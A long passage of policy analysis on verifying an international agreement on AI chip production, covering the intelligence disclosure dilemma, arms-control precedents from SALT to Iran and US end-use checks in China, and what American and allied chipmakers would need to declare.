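In Carnegie and Carson's terms, a government faces a disclosure dilemma when revealing what it knows would help to enforce an agreement but would also let others adapt in harmful ways. There is no dilemma if the government does not care about the violation, since it can stay quiet, or if the violator cannot adapt, since the government can then speak freely. For example, a poor country that learns a satellite is watching its nuclear site may be unable to afford to move the site underground. China could afford to move some chip production, and it could also question its engineers.

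The best-known example of the dilemma is probably false. After the Second World War, a former Royal Air Force officer claimed that Winston Churchill had left Coventry without extra air defences, despite a warning from codebreakers, to avoid revealing that Britain could read German messages. Historians have rejected the story, but War on the Rocks explains that people still call this kind of choice the "Coventry Dilemma".

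In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won it support at home and abroad. The following year, a CIA memorandum complained that American intelligence had revealed so much about its work that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the US government had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help to rally other countries, but they kept the information private.

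Carnegie and Carson see two problems with the compromise of publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details. Investigators often need those details to check the claim, and without them other governments suspect manipulation, especially when the accuser has an interest in the outcome. The United States would clearly have such an interest in a dispute over Chinese chips.

Even a leaked document may prove little if nobody can say where it came from. In 2012 the Associated Press published a page of nuclear weapon calculations, apparently from Iran. An article in Foreign Policy (2012) argued that the page could not strengthen the case against Iran because outsiders knew too little about it.

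American estimates have also been badly wrong. The US intelligence community concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman recount that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption, because analysts thought Iraq was so good at hiding things that they did not expect to find direct evidence. A government that remembers this might reasonably ask Washington for evidence to support its claims about Chinese chip plants.

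The United States could show its evidence only to close allies, but this often persuades too few countries. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need votes from Ghana and Estonia on the board.

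### When governments share intelligence with inspectors

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can keep secrets. It receives the intelligence, has its own experts assess it and publishes their conclusions without the sensitive details. If the body also has inspectors, they can use the intelligence as a lead to collect new evidence that can be shown to everyone.

The IAEA already works partly in this way. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that its inspectors regularly check declared nuclear sites but depend on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to help find secret ones. Earlier IAEA arrangements, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, makes a similar point: intelligence agencies are better at finding the first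 signs of cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. He thinks that sharing has become more common, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran, although it is risky for both sides. (The inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had closer and more damaging links with intelligence agencies.)

Some statistical evidence suggests that confidentiality helps. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second finding is less certain than the first, because governments also strengthened nuclear inspections in other ways after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb, and those changes may explain some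 of the fall.

Officials at several international organisations told Carnegie and Carson that sensitive information rarely leaks, partly because governments show it to only a few staff. One admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Members used the systems anyway because most others could not get in. That would do little to reassure the United States if China was one of the states that got in.

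Governments also choose what to share. Carnegie and Carson expect them to report their rivals' violations and keep quiet about their own and their friends'. A body monitoring chip production might therefore receive many American tips about Chinese plants and none about American ones. The tips might balance out if China had a similar number of informants in Taiwan and South Korea. Otherwise, China would have some reason to see the body as an American tool.

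### How the Soviet Union kept its missile numbers secret

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. The Soviet delegation would not say how many missiles its country had, so the Americans presented their estimates of Soviet forces and the two sides negotiated from those. A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them.

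The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles but did not list how many either side had. American officials put the Soviet total at 1,618. Coe and Vaynman classify the first SALT agreements as a closed deal, one that needed no inspections because satellites could count missile silos.

The Americans revealed something about their intelligence in these talks, because Soviet generals could compare each American estimate with the true number and see which weapons the Americans could count accurately by satellite. But this also helped Washington, because a country is less likely to hide missiles if it knows its rival can count them. The Soviet Union gave away very little, and since it had stated no figures, nobody could catch it in a false one.

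This changed with SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979. The United States had insisted on an agreed data base, and when the Soviet side accepted the idea, its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly told the Americans that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the figures, which are for 1 November 1978:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
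|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project) limited each country to 2,400 launchers and bombers at first, and to 2,250 from 1981. On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 34. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

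American intelligence probably learned little from the Soviet figures. By disclosing them, the Soviet Union gave up the freedom to deny them later and some of its secrecy towards its own people. The United States gave up less because its own totals were largely public, but by accepting the Soviet figures it confirmed that they were close to its estimates.

Both sides had also chosen things that are easy to count. At a closed hearing in 1977, Senator John Glenn asked how anyone could know the number of warheads a missile could carry. He said the Soviet Union might test a missile with four or five when it had room for 50. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that using an untested design would be a terrible risk. Several of his other answers about monitoring are missing from *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), the version that the government later allowed the Senate Foreign Relations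 Committee to publish.

Satellites cannot measure chip production, so it is more like Glenn's warheads than like missile silos. If Washington opened talks on chips by presenting its own figures for Chinese production, they would be less reliable than the figures it presented for Soviet missiles. They would also reveal more about American sources, because fewer kinds of source could have produced them.

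### Challenging a false declaration

Suppose China declares that it made 100,000 AI chips in March, but American analysts estimate that it made 150,000, with a standard deviation of 30,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 5% chance that China made 100,000 or fewer.

Most of this confidence comes from one engineer who sees production reports. The other sources, which are satellite photographs, customs records and company accounts, suggest 110,000 chips, give or take 60,000. From these sources alone, the chance that China made 100,000 or fewer would be 43%. The United States is fairly sure that China is lying, but the evidence it can safely show makes this only slightly more likely than not.

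If the United States says nothing, the engineer stays safe. It can look for a second source, and BIS can use the engineer's reports to choose which plants to restrict. A government that cared mainly about export controls might be satisfied with this. But the undeclared chips accumulate at 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, and other members of the agreement keep believing that China is complying.

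The United States may also keep quiet about a violation to preserve the agreement. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken an agreement by showing members how common cheating is and how much they have to fear from it. If Congress learned that China was hiding a third of its chips, it might want the United States to leave the agreement, even if quiet pressure could have brought China back into compliance.

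In **a bare challenge**, the United States would say that the true number is about 150,000 but give no evidence. China would deny it, and other governments would struggle to decide whom to believe. They might recall that BIS's figure for Huawei in 2025 was only about a quarter of later estimates.

Chinese security officers would take the number more seriously, because they could confirm that it was about right. If only 12 people see the national total, the officers would have a short list of suspects. The United States could say only that China's figure looked low. That would be safer for the engineer but even less persuasive to everyone else.

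The reason for **an inspection request** can be easier to hide. Suppose the agreement covers 40 declared plants and inspectors visit four each month, chosen at random. The engineer says the extra chips come from one of the 40, so the United States arranges for that plant to be one of that month's four. China cannot be sure this was deliberate, since the plant had a 10% chance of a visit that month anyway.

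China will become more suspicious, though. If it thought there was a 5% chance that the Americans knew about the plant, and was certain they would send inspectors if they knew, the visit should raise its estimate to about 34%. The United States could instead wait for the plant to come up by chance. That would take ten months on average, and in that time China would make another 500,000 undeclared chips.

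An undeclared building is a harder case because it would not be on the list for random visits. The Americans would need some other reason to ask about it, such as unusually high power use. The engineer's information would help here too, since analysts who know where to look are more likely to find a clue they can show openly. If inspectors then found an empty building, the Americans would not know whether the engineer had been wrong or China had emptied it after receiving the request.

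**Disclosure to a neutral body** would let two or three experts read the engineer's reports, compare them with information from other countries, and order an inspection in the body's own name, so China would not know who had complained. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty while protecting the methods. A published range of 120,000 to 180,000 would be enough to cast doubt on China's figure of 100,000.

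Unlike the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, this body could not show the Chinese government what it received. Even a discreet body would have trouble if the information came from a single engineer, because its experts would have nothing to check the engineer's account against. They would probably send inspectors, which would bring back some of the risk of requesting an inspection.

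A neutral body is the most attractive of the four options if the United States trusts it, but no such body exists for chips. Without one, the United States should probably stay silent for a few months while it looks for a clue that could justify an inspection, and then request the inspection. Silence makes less sense as the hidden stock grows, because the source is of little use to verification if the United States never acts on what it learns.

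Repeated challenges make a source much harder to hide. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and each challenge rests on facts known to 300 of them. If the three groups are unrelated, only about 30 employees would have known the facts behind the first two challenges, and about three would have known the facts behind all three. An engineer who supplied those facts may be reasonably safe after one inspection but in serious danger after the third.

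### What China could learn from a true declaration

American secrets would be at some risk even if China told the truth. Suppose China correctly declares that it made 480,000 processor dies and 1 million HBM stacks in a month, and the United States questions only the HBM figure. China knows the figure is right, so it learns the American estimate is wrong. It also learns that the Americans have either a good estimate for dies or none at all. After several rounds, China would have a fair idea of where it could cheat without being caught.

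China could learn faster how large an error the Americans can detect if it made small errors on purpose. It might understate its packaging output by 5% one quarter, 10% the next and 20% the one after. If the Americans first questioned the figures at 20%, China would know roughly where the threshold was, and it could explain the error as a clerical mistake.

American officials considered the value of this kind of uncertainty during SALT. In February 1978, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported to the Senate committee that the Soviet Union could not be sure how well the United States could monitor an agreement. The agency called a slightly less than 50% chance of detecting a violation "low confidence", but expected a cautious Soviet planner to see the same odds as "high risk". If Washington had revealed how good its monitoring was, cheating might therefore have looked safer.

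The same report credits the United States with promptly asking the Soviet Union about any unusual activity. These questions probably also discouraged cheating by showing that the Americans were watching, but each one gave the Soviets some information about what the Americans could see. The parts of the report that the government released do not discuss this drawback.

The United States could make its questions less informative by also asking about figures it believes. If it queried every doubtful figure and a quarter of the others, China could no longer assume that a question meant disagreement. This would waste some of the inspectors' time and annoy honest plant managers.

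A less risky method is to base questions on public estimates where good ones exist. Epoch AI and IDC agree closely on how many AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025, so an American official could cite them to challenge a much lower Chinese figure without revealing anything secret. BIS similarly cited unclassified information in December 2024 to justify its new restrictions. This method would not work for spare parts, because there are no public estimates of them, or for the origin of Huawei's newest memory, because public accounts of it conflict. American questions about either would be more likely to point to a secret source.

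## Cases where export denial and inspection ran side by side

Governments have often refused to sell a country technology while asking it to open its plants to inspectors. Six cases since 1968 offer a rough test of the argument that a state denied technology will refuse to declare what it has, or will lie about it. The questions for each case are what the state declared, what others refused to sell it, whether anyone used its information against it, whether declaring brought relief, and how the arrangement ended.

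Whether export denial encourages honest declaration depends on its target. Suppliers may deny exports to outsiders, who have not joined an agreement, or to violators, who have broken it. Both have a reason to declare honestly, because doing so could in principle end the denial. A party in good standing cannot end the denial this way, because it has already joined, declared and complied. China would be in that position if it joined a chip agreement while the export controls stayed in place.

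### Nuclear safeguards and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the figures. Baker counts only 10 states that have not made this promise in some treaty, and five of those are the recognised nuclear powers.

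India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their sales. Since 1992 the group's members have generally refused major nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons that does not put all its nuclear material under inspection, though they made an exception for India in 2008. A country refused under this rule can end the refusal by declaring all its nuclear material and accepting inspection.

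The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members for restraint in selling equipment that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel, whoever the buyer is, because such equipment can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Suppliers may therefore refuse even a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a perfect record. Developing countries have long complained that this breaks the treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

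In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. The standard inspection agreement later required the agency to protect commercial secrets and let a country object to particular inspectors.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which comes fairly close to a capacity declaration. A country that accepts it declares where it makes centrifuge parts and describes the scale of operations at each place. It also reports its exports of equipment on a list that the drafters took largely from the suppliers' control list.

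There is no well-documented case of a supplier using a country's safeguards declarations to decide what to refuse it. Suppliers have had little need to, since they refuse whole categories of equipment. Whether a country has two reactors or three does not affect whether it can buy centrifuges. Export denial and inspection have operated together for half a century, and Baker finds no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest inspection system, though weaker versions had several.

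Iran is a partial exception. Its officials have said that they hid their enrichment programme from the 1980s onwards because American pressure kept blocking open purchases. This explanation is convenient for them, but the United States did apply such pressure. In 1997, for example, it persuaded China to abandon plans to help Iran build a uranium conversion plant.

### Chemical plants and the Australia Group

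In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran. The attacker was plainly Iraq, which had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The following year some exporting countries began to coordinate their licences for such chemicals, in what became the Australia Group. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and requires members to declare civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern.

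The convention requires members to declare each plant's production capacity, as well as the amount it made, for one category of chemicals that have some commercial uses but could also go into weapons. It defines capacity as the quantity a plant could make in a year with its existing process, normally as demonstrated by a test run in ideal conditions.

For chemicals that industry uses in bulk, a plant reports its output only within a band, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a competitor cannot tell whether it made 250 tonnes or 900. Chemical companies took part in the negotiations and pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Other member governments, including those in the Australia Group, can still read the declarations.

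Since 2000 the convention has barred its members from trading the middle category of chemicals with non-members. Controls between members have caused more argument, because the convention says that members should not hinder each other's peaceful chemical trade. Australia Group countries said in 1992 that they would review their controls on convention members that complied, but they still required licences after 1997. Iran and others objected. The group's members reply that licensing stops very few legitimate sales.

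This mild form of denial applies even to parties in good standing, and it has coexisted with honest declarations by most members for nearly 30 years. No government is publicly known to have used the industry declarations to choose targets for export controls. The convention's worst failure had a different cause, which was that Syria joined in 2013, declared only part of its programme and used chemical weapons again. In 2023 the members responded to Syria's violations by recommending that countries stop selling it certain chemicals and equipment.

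### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other production sites.

The Australia Group also controls exports of biological equipment, and these controls became one of the main disputes. Iran, China and several other countries wanted the protocol to free members from them, or at least to let members challenge a refusal. The United States and its allies wanted to keep the controls. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats, that they would put biodefence and company secrets at risk, and that the protocol could weaken export controls.

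The country that walked out was therefore one of those denying exports, whereas under the argument about disclosure, the target should be the one to refuse. The United States feared losing its export controls and also had its own laboratories to protect. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts.

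Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary political disputes, which the technology made harder to settle. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets. The convention still has no standing verification system.

The quarrel over exports clearly hurt the protocol, but it is hard to say how much. The Bush administration thought the inspections would not work, so it would probably have rejected the draft even if nobody had mentioned the Australia Group.

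### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors dismantle them. Iraq was already under a near-total trade embargo for its violations, and the Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had met these demands.

Iraq's early declarations were false. It concealed most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

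In 1996 the UN Security Council approved a mechanism for monitoring sales to Iraq of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Iraq and the exporting country would each report a sale to a joint UN unit, and inspectors could then visit the equipment. If the exporter reported 10 pumps and Iraq reported eight, the unit would know that two were unaccounted for. The mechanism was meant to let trade resume safely, but it was never fully tested because the embargo lasted until 2003.

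Iraq had good reason to doubt the promise of sanctions relief. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Washington wanted Saddam Hussein out of power and was secretly helping his opponents.

Inspections in Iraq could also help people trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so thorough inspectors had to enter them, but there they would learn how he protected himself. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

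Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such places. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These recordings are unusually good evidence of motive because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American leaders mostly took its obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had posed no danger to Iraq, it would have had no reason to refuse them and the war would have been avoided. That conclusion is probably too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a government with such plans has other reasons to keep inspectors away from its scientists and papers.

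### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and UN sanctions followed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, China, Russia and European powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection. In January 2016 it received relief from most UN and European nuclear sanctions and many American ones.

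Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, which are among the hardest centrifuge parts to make, and reported changes to it. It also declared the machines that made these parts and where those machines were. Suppliers restrict exports of the same kinds of machine, so Iran was disclosing equipment it would have had trouble replacing. This is the closest case to declaring the tools in a chip plant.

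The deal also replaced some export denial with supervised trade. A committee of the parties reviewed proposed sales of listed nuclear and dual-use goods, normally within 20 to 30 working days, and advised the Security Council on whether to approve them. The IAEA or the seller's government could later check how Iran was using the goods. This procurement channel received only a few dozen applications in its first years, perhaps because exporters and banks still feared American sanctions.

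In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the nuclear limits. Under severe denial, Iran stayed within the main limits for about 14 months before exceeding the first of them in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the extra information and access that the deal required. Iranian leaders said they would reverse these steps if the sanctions were lifted. This supports the incompatibility argument, though it also shows that honest declarations can continue for a couple of years after the loss of the sanctions relief given in exchange for them.

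Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. After assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, Iranian officials alleged that inspectors had revealed the victims' names. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have exploited the agency's cameras there. The IAEA rejected these charges, and Iran has never produced convincing public proof.

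In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had declared all three, but the attackers did not need its declarations to find them. An exile group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments had revealed Fordow in 2009. The attackers might still have learned details from the IAEA's confidential inspection reports on Iran, such as how many centrifuges of each type were installed at a site. They would not have needed a spy to get these reports, which regularly reach the press within hours.

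Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes, UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and another war followed in 2026. The agency's continuous record of centrifuge production had ended in 2021, so outsiders already lacked a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges. Any government considering its own declaration will notice that inspection did not protect the sites Iran had declared.

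### American inspectors in Chinese companies

For more than 20 years, China has let American officials inspect some of its companies to enforce the export controls. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine or that it is using American goods as promised.

In 2002 Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that American officials in China had conducted none of these checks on chipmaking equipment and that 700 checks on other goods were outstanding, according to USINFO (2002), a State Department news service. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry agreed on procedures for the visits. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presented this as a bargain in which better checks would allow more high-technology exports to China. By October a senior American official reported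 that the visits had met no resistance and had found no diverted goods (USINFO, 2004).

The agreement is classified, but some of its terms are known. According to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a law firm's summary of a congressional report, American officials need Chinese approval for each visit and must visit within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries they have up to five years. A machine could therefore be moved to a forbidden plant after six months with little risk that an inspector would notice.

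From 2007, the United States let selected Chinese plants, called validated end-users, import approved items without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted on-site reviews. SMIC, which went on the Entity List 13 years later, was one of the first. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) questioned whether the programme could ensure that chipmaking equipment was used as intended. The GAO wanted the programme suspended in China until the two governments agreed on how to conduct the reviews. The Commerce Department replied that the 2004 agreement was enough.

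The checks then stopped, and Kurland (2024), in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, told a Senate subcommittee that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed one in over two years. Kurland was a senior enforcement official at BIS, which had reasons to blame Beijing. China's pandemic restrictions may also explain part of the period without checks.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced its sweeping chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also set deadlines for checks on foreign companies. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the much harsher Entity List. Companies on the Unverified List can no longer receive goods under licence exceptions, and they must sign a statement before receiving goods that need no licence. The bureau's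 *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory maker YMTC, and removed nine that had passed their checks.

Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022) reported that China's commerce ministry called the American measures "technological bullying" but welcomed the nine removals. The ministry also began to allow visits. In December BIS took about 25 more Chinese organisations off its lists after successful checks. It added nine Russian companies, whose government was still preventing checks, to the Entity List. In August 2023 BIS removed another 27 Chinese organisations, and its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) credits the 60-day policy with getting the visits scheduled.

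The timing supports BIS's account. The end of China's pandemic restrictions cannot explain the first group of successful checks, because China did not reopen its borders until January 2023. Kurland counted more than 130 checks completed in China in the year after the policy began. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) shows that checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong also jumped, from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024.

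Of the six cases, this one is the best evidence that denial and inspection can work together. The United States threatened specific companies with a specific restriction, China could remove the threat by admitting an inspector, and BIS kept its word. Chinese officials evidently agreed, as Global Times quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the August removals showed the two sides could address specific concerns through communication.

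But the relief covered only the Unverified List. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved YMTC and the lithography company SMEE from that list to the Entity List, only 10 weeks after it had put YMTC on the Unverified List. BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) describes the reasons for the move as unrelated to any blocked check. Allowing an inspection would therefore not have protected a company that Washington already wanted to restrict. The same announcement added 21 Chinese organisations involved in AI chips to the Entity List.

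Senior US officials took the same position. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to Beijing a week after the August 2023 removals, and her delegation explained what it expected from the checks. It rejected Chinese requests to ease the controls on advanced technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023). Cooperation was still incomplete that December, when BIS added 13 more Chinese organisations to the Unverified List because it could not confirm that they were legitimate, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports.

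BIS openly uses what it learns from these visits to deny exports. If a check goes badly or cannot be completed, its staff are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list, and they may open an investigation. But the inspector general found that 99 of 642 checks on shipments between 2020 and 2024 had stayed open for months or years, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases, BIS added Chinese parties with bad or incomplete results to the watch list only after the auditors pointed out the omission.

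China probably tolerates these inspections because they are rare and narrow. BIS checked about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong over those five years. An inspector checking whether an American etching machine is still in the right building may learn other things, but the company does not have to disclose its yield, stocks or other suppliers.

### How well the cases fit chip production

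A chip agreement would differ from all six cases because the facts that a party in good standing declares could help others restrict an industry central to that party's civilian economy.

| Case | Target of the denial | Civilian industry affected | Could declared facts make the denial more effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Outsiders; all buyers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment | Small | Hardly, since suppliers refuse whole categories |
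| Chemical weapons | Outsiders and violators; mild controls on members | Very large | Hardly, since most goods have several suppliers |
| Biological protocol | Members, through export licences | Large | Perhaps, but it never took effect |
| Iraq | A violator | Nearly the whole economy | They were more useful for a coup or an attack |
| Iran | A violator; a party in good standing in 2018–2019 | Small for enrichment, but sanctions hit oil and banking | Yes, for centrifuge production |
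| End-use checks | A rival with no agreement to violate | Large | Yes, but only for American goods |
| Chip agreement | A party in good standing | Very large | Yes |

The nuclear case is a popular model for AI, and some proposals would copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty quite closely. The treaty's bargain is easier to accept, though, because a country that cannot buy centrifuges can still buy reactor fuel. The equivalent for AI would be to sell China finished chips while withholding the tools to make them. The United States has roughly that policy now, but China has bought few of the chips because it wants its own industry.

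Nuclear experience gives more reason to expect that states would disclose their chip plants' addresses. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases. However, disclosing a chip plant's address can help BIS put the plant on the Entity List and cut off its supplies, a risk that disclosing a power plant's address does not carry.

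The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that companies in a vast civilian industry will declare their capacity to an international body. Its reporting bands might also protect Chinese chipmakers, but a wide band would weaken the check. If China declared only that it made between 200,000 and 1 million AI chips a year, it could hide hundreds of thousands of them without making a false declaration.

Iraq's experience applies least to chip-making. Saddam feared for his life, and inspectors needed to see the sites that protected him. Inspectors in a Chinese foundry would threaten its production, and perhaps some military secrets, but not the survival of the Chinese government. Both sides also have more room to bargain over money when a leader's safety is not at stake.

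The end-use checks are the closest political parallel to mutual disclosure of chip-making capacity, since they involve the same two governments, the same agency and some of the same companies. Washington got access by offering relief that did it little harm. A full declaration of chip production would reveal far more than a visit to one machine, and China would presumably want more in return, such as licences for spare parts or servicing. Such an offer might be possible because many Chinese plants make chips for cars and appliances, and BIS could license parts for them without doing much to increase China's output of AI chips.

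## What American and allied chipmakers would have to declare

American officials carry out end-use checks on Chinese companies, but neither government has announced a matching right for Chinese officials to visit American companies. China would hardly declare all its chip-making capacity on such one-sided terms. It would want the United States and its allies to reciprocate, which could mean at least three things.

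### Three meanings of reciprocity

The simplest form of reciprocity is for both sides to answer the same questions. If China has to state its output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so does the United States. Reciprocity could also mean that both declarations cover the same share of the capacity that matters, or that disclosure harms both sides equally.

If the United States and China each answered the same questions about their own territory, they could disclose very different shares of their companies' chips. Suppose American companies obtain 10 million AI chips a year, of which plants in the United States finish only 100,000, while Chinese companies obtain 1 million, all finished in China. The United States would declare 1% of its companies' chips, while China would declare all of its companies' chips.

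America's allies would have to declare their chips too for the American side to cover the same share as China, and even then the American side could have far more undeclared chips. If both declarations covered 95% of chips, the Chinese side could have 50,000 undeclared chips a year and the American side 500,000, which is half of China's output. The American side would have to cover 99.5% to bring its number down to 50,000.

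For the declarations to harm both sides equally, the American side would have to declare more than China. China has most to lose from declaring its memory output, foreign tools and spare parts. The same information from the American side would be less useful to China, because American and allied plants depend on few Chinese suppliers (rare earths are the main exception). But if China left out items that the American side declares, Washington would be less sure of the Chinese total. This is a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, which Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

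Harm is also hard to compare. A government that refuses to declare its stock of a part has to explain why, and the explanation may reveal that the part is scarce. The share covered is probably the best of the three standards for checking compliance, because it determines how many chips could go unseen.

Asking both sides the same questions can still produce lopsided disclosure. TSMC counts processes of 7 nanometres and below as advanced, while Epoch AI tracks only the 3- and 5-nanometre families, because the leading American AI chips use those. SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI processors on a process usually compared with 7 nanometres. A declaration form that covered only 5 nanometres and below would therefore include nearly all American AI processors and hardly any Chinese ones. A 7-nanometre threshold would fix this but would also bring in many phone chips.

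### Why plants on American soil are not enough

TSMC's plants are mostly in Taiwan, but in 2025 it earned 75% of its revenue from companies with headquarters in North America. Its first plant in Arizona began volume production of 4-nanometre chips at the end of 2024. By the time of its 2025 annual report, TSMC was equipping a second plant there for 3-nanometre chips and building a third.

The report describes two advanced packaging plants in the United States, but only as plans. Most processors made in Arizona therefore probably had to go to Asia to be packaged into AI chips. If a chip counts as made where packaging joins its processor to its memory, the United States could honestly have declared very few AI chips for 2025.

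Most HBM comes from South Korea. Micron, the only American maker, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the world market at $9.5 billion for roughly the same months, so Micron had about a fifth of it and the two Korean companies had nearly all the rest. Micron has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, so a declaration limited to production in the United States would cover little of even Micron's share.

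American companies design the great majority of the chips that use these components. In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and about 87% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main method of advanced packaging. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts both figures above 90%. A Chinese official who saw only the American plants would learn almost nothing about the supply of AI chips to American companies.

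The American side has to include at least Taiwan and South Korea, and probably Japan and the Netherlands for chipmaking tools. Including Taiwan is awkward because Beijing claims the island and would object to Taiwan's government signing as a state, so TSMC might have to report directly to an international body. Counting capacity by territory would also make China declare some foreign-owned plants, such as TSMC's in Nanjing.

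### What the form would ask

| Item | Unit | How often | Who supplies the figures | What China would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Wafers started, and the most the plant could start, by process | Monthly figures, filed each quarter | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | How many processors the American side could make if it gave up other chips |
| HBM | Gigabytes made, and capacity, by generation | Monthly figures, filed each quarter | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | How many AI chips the memory supply allows |
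| Advanced packaging | Packages finished, and capacity | Monthly figures, filed each quarter | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | How many AI chips the plants finished |
| Critical tools | Machines delivered, by type and plant | Every six months | ASML and the main American and Japanese toolmakers | How fast capacity could grow over the next year or two |
| Plants under construction | Planned capacity, process and opening date | Yearly, with notice of changes | All the chipmakers above | How fast capacity could grow after that |
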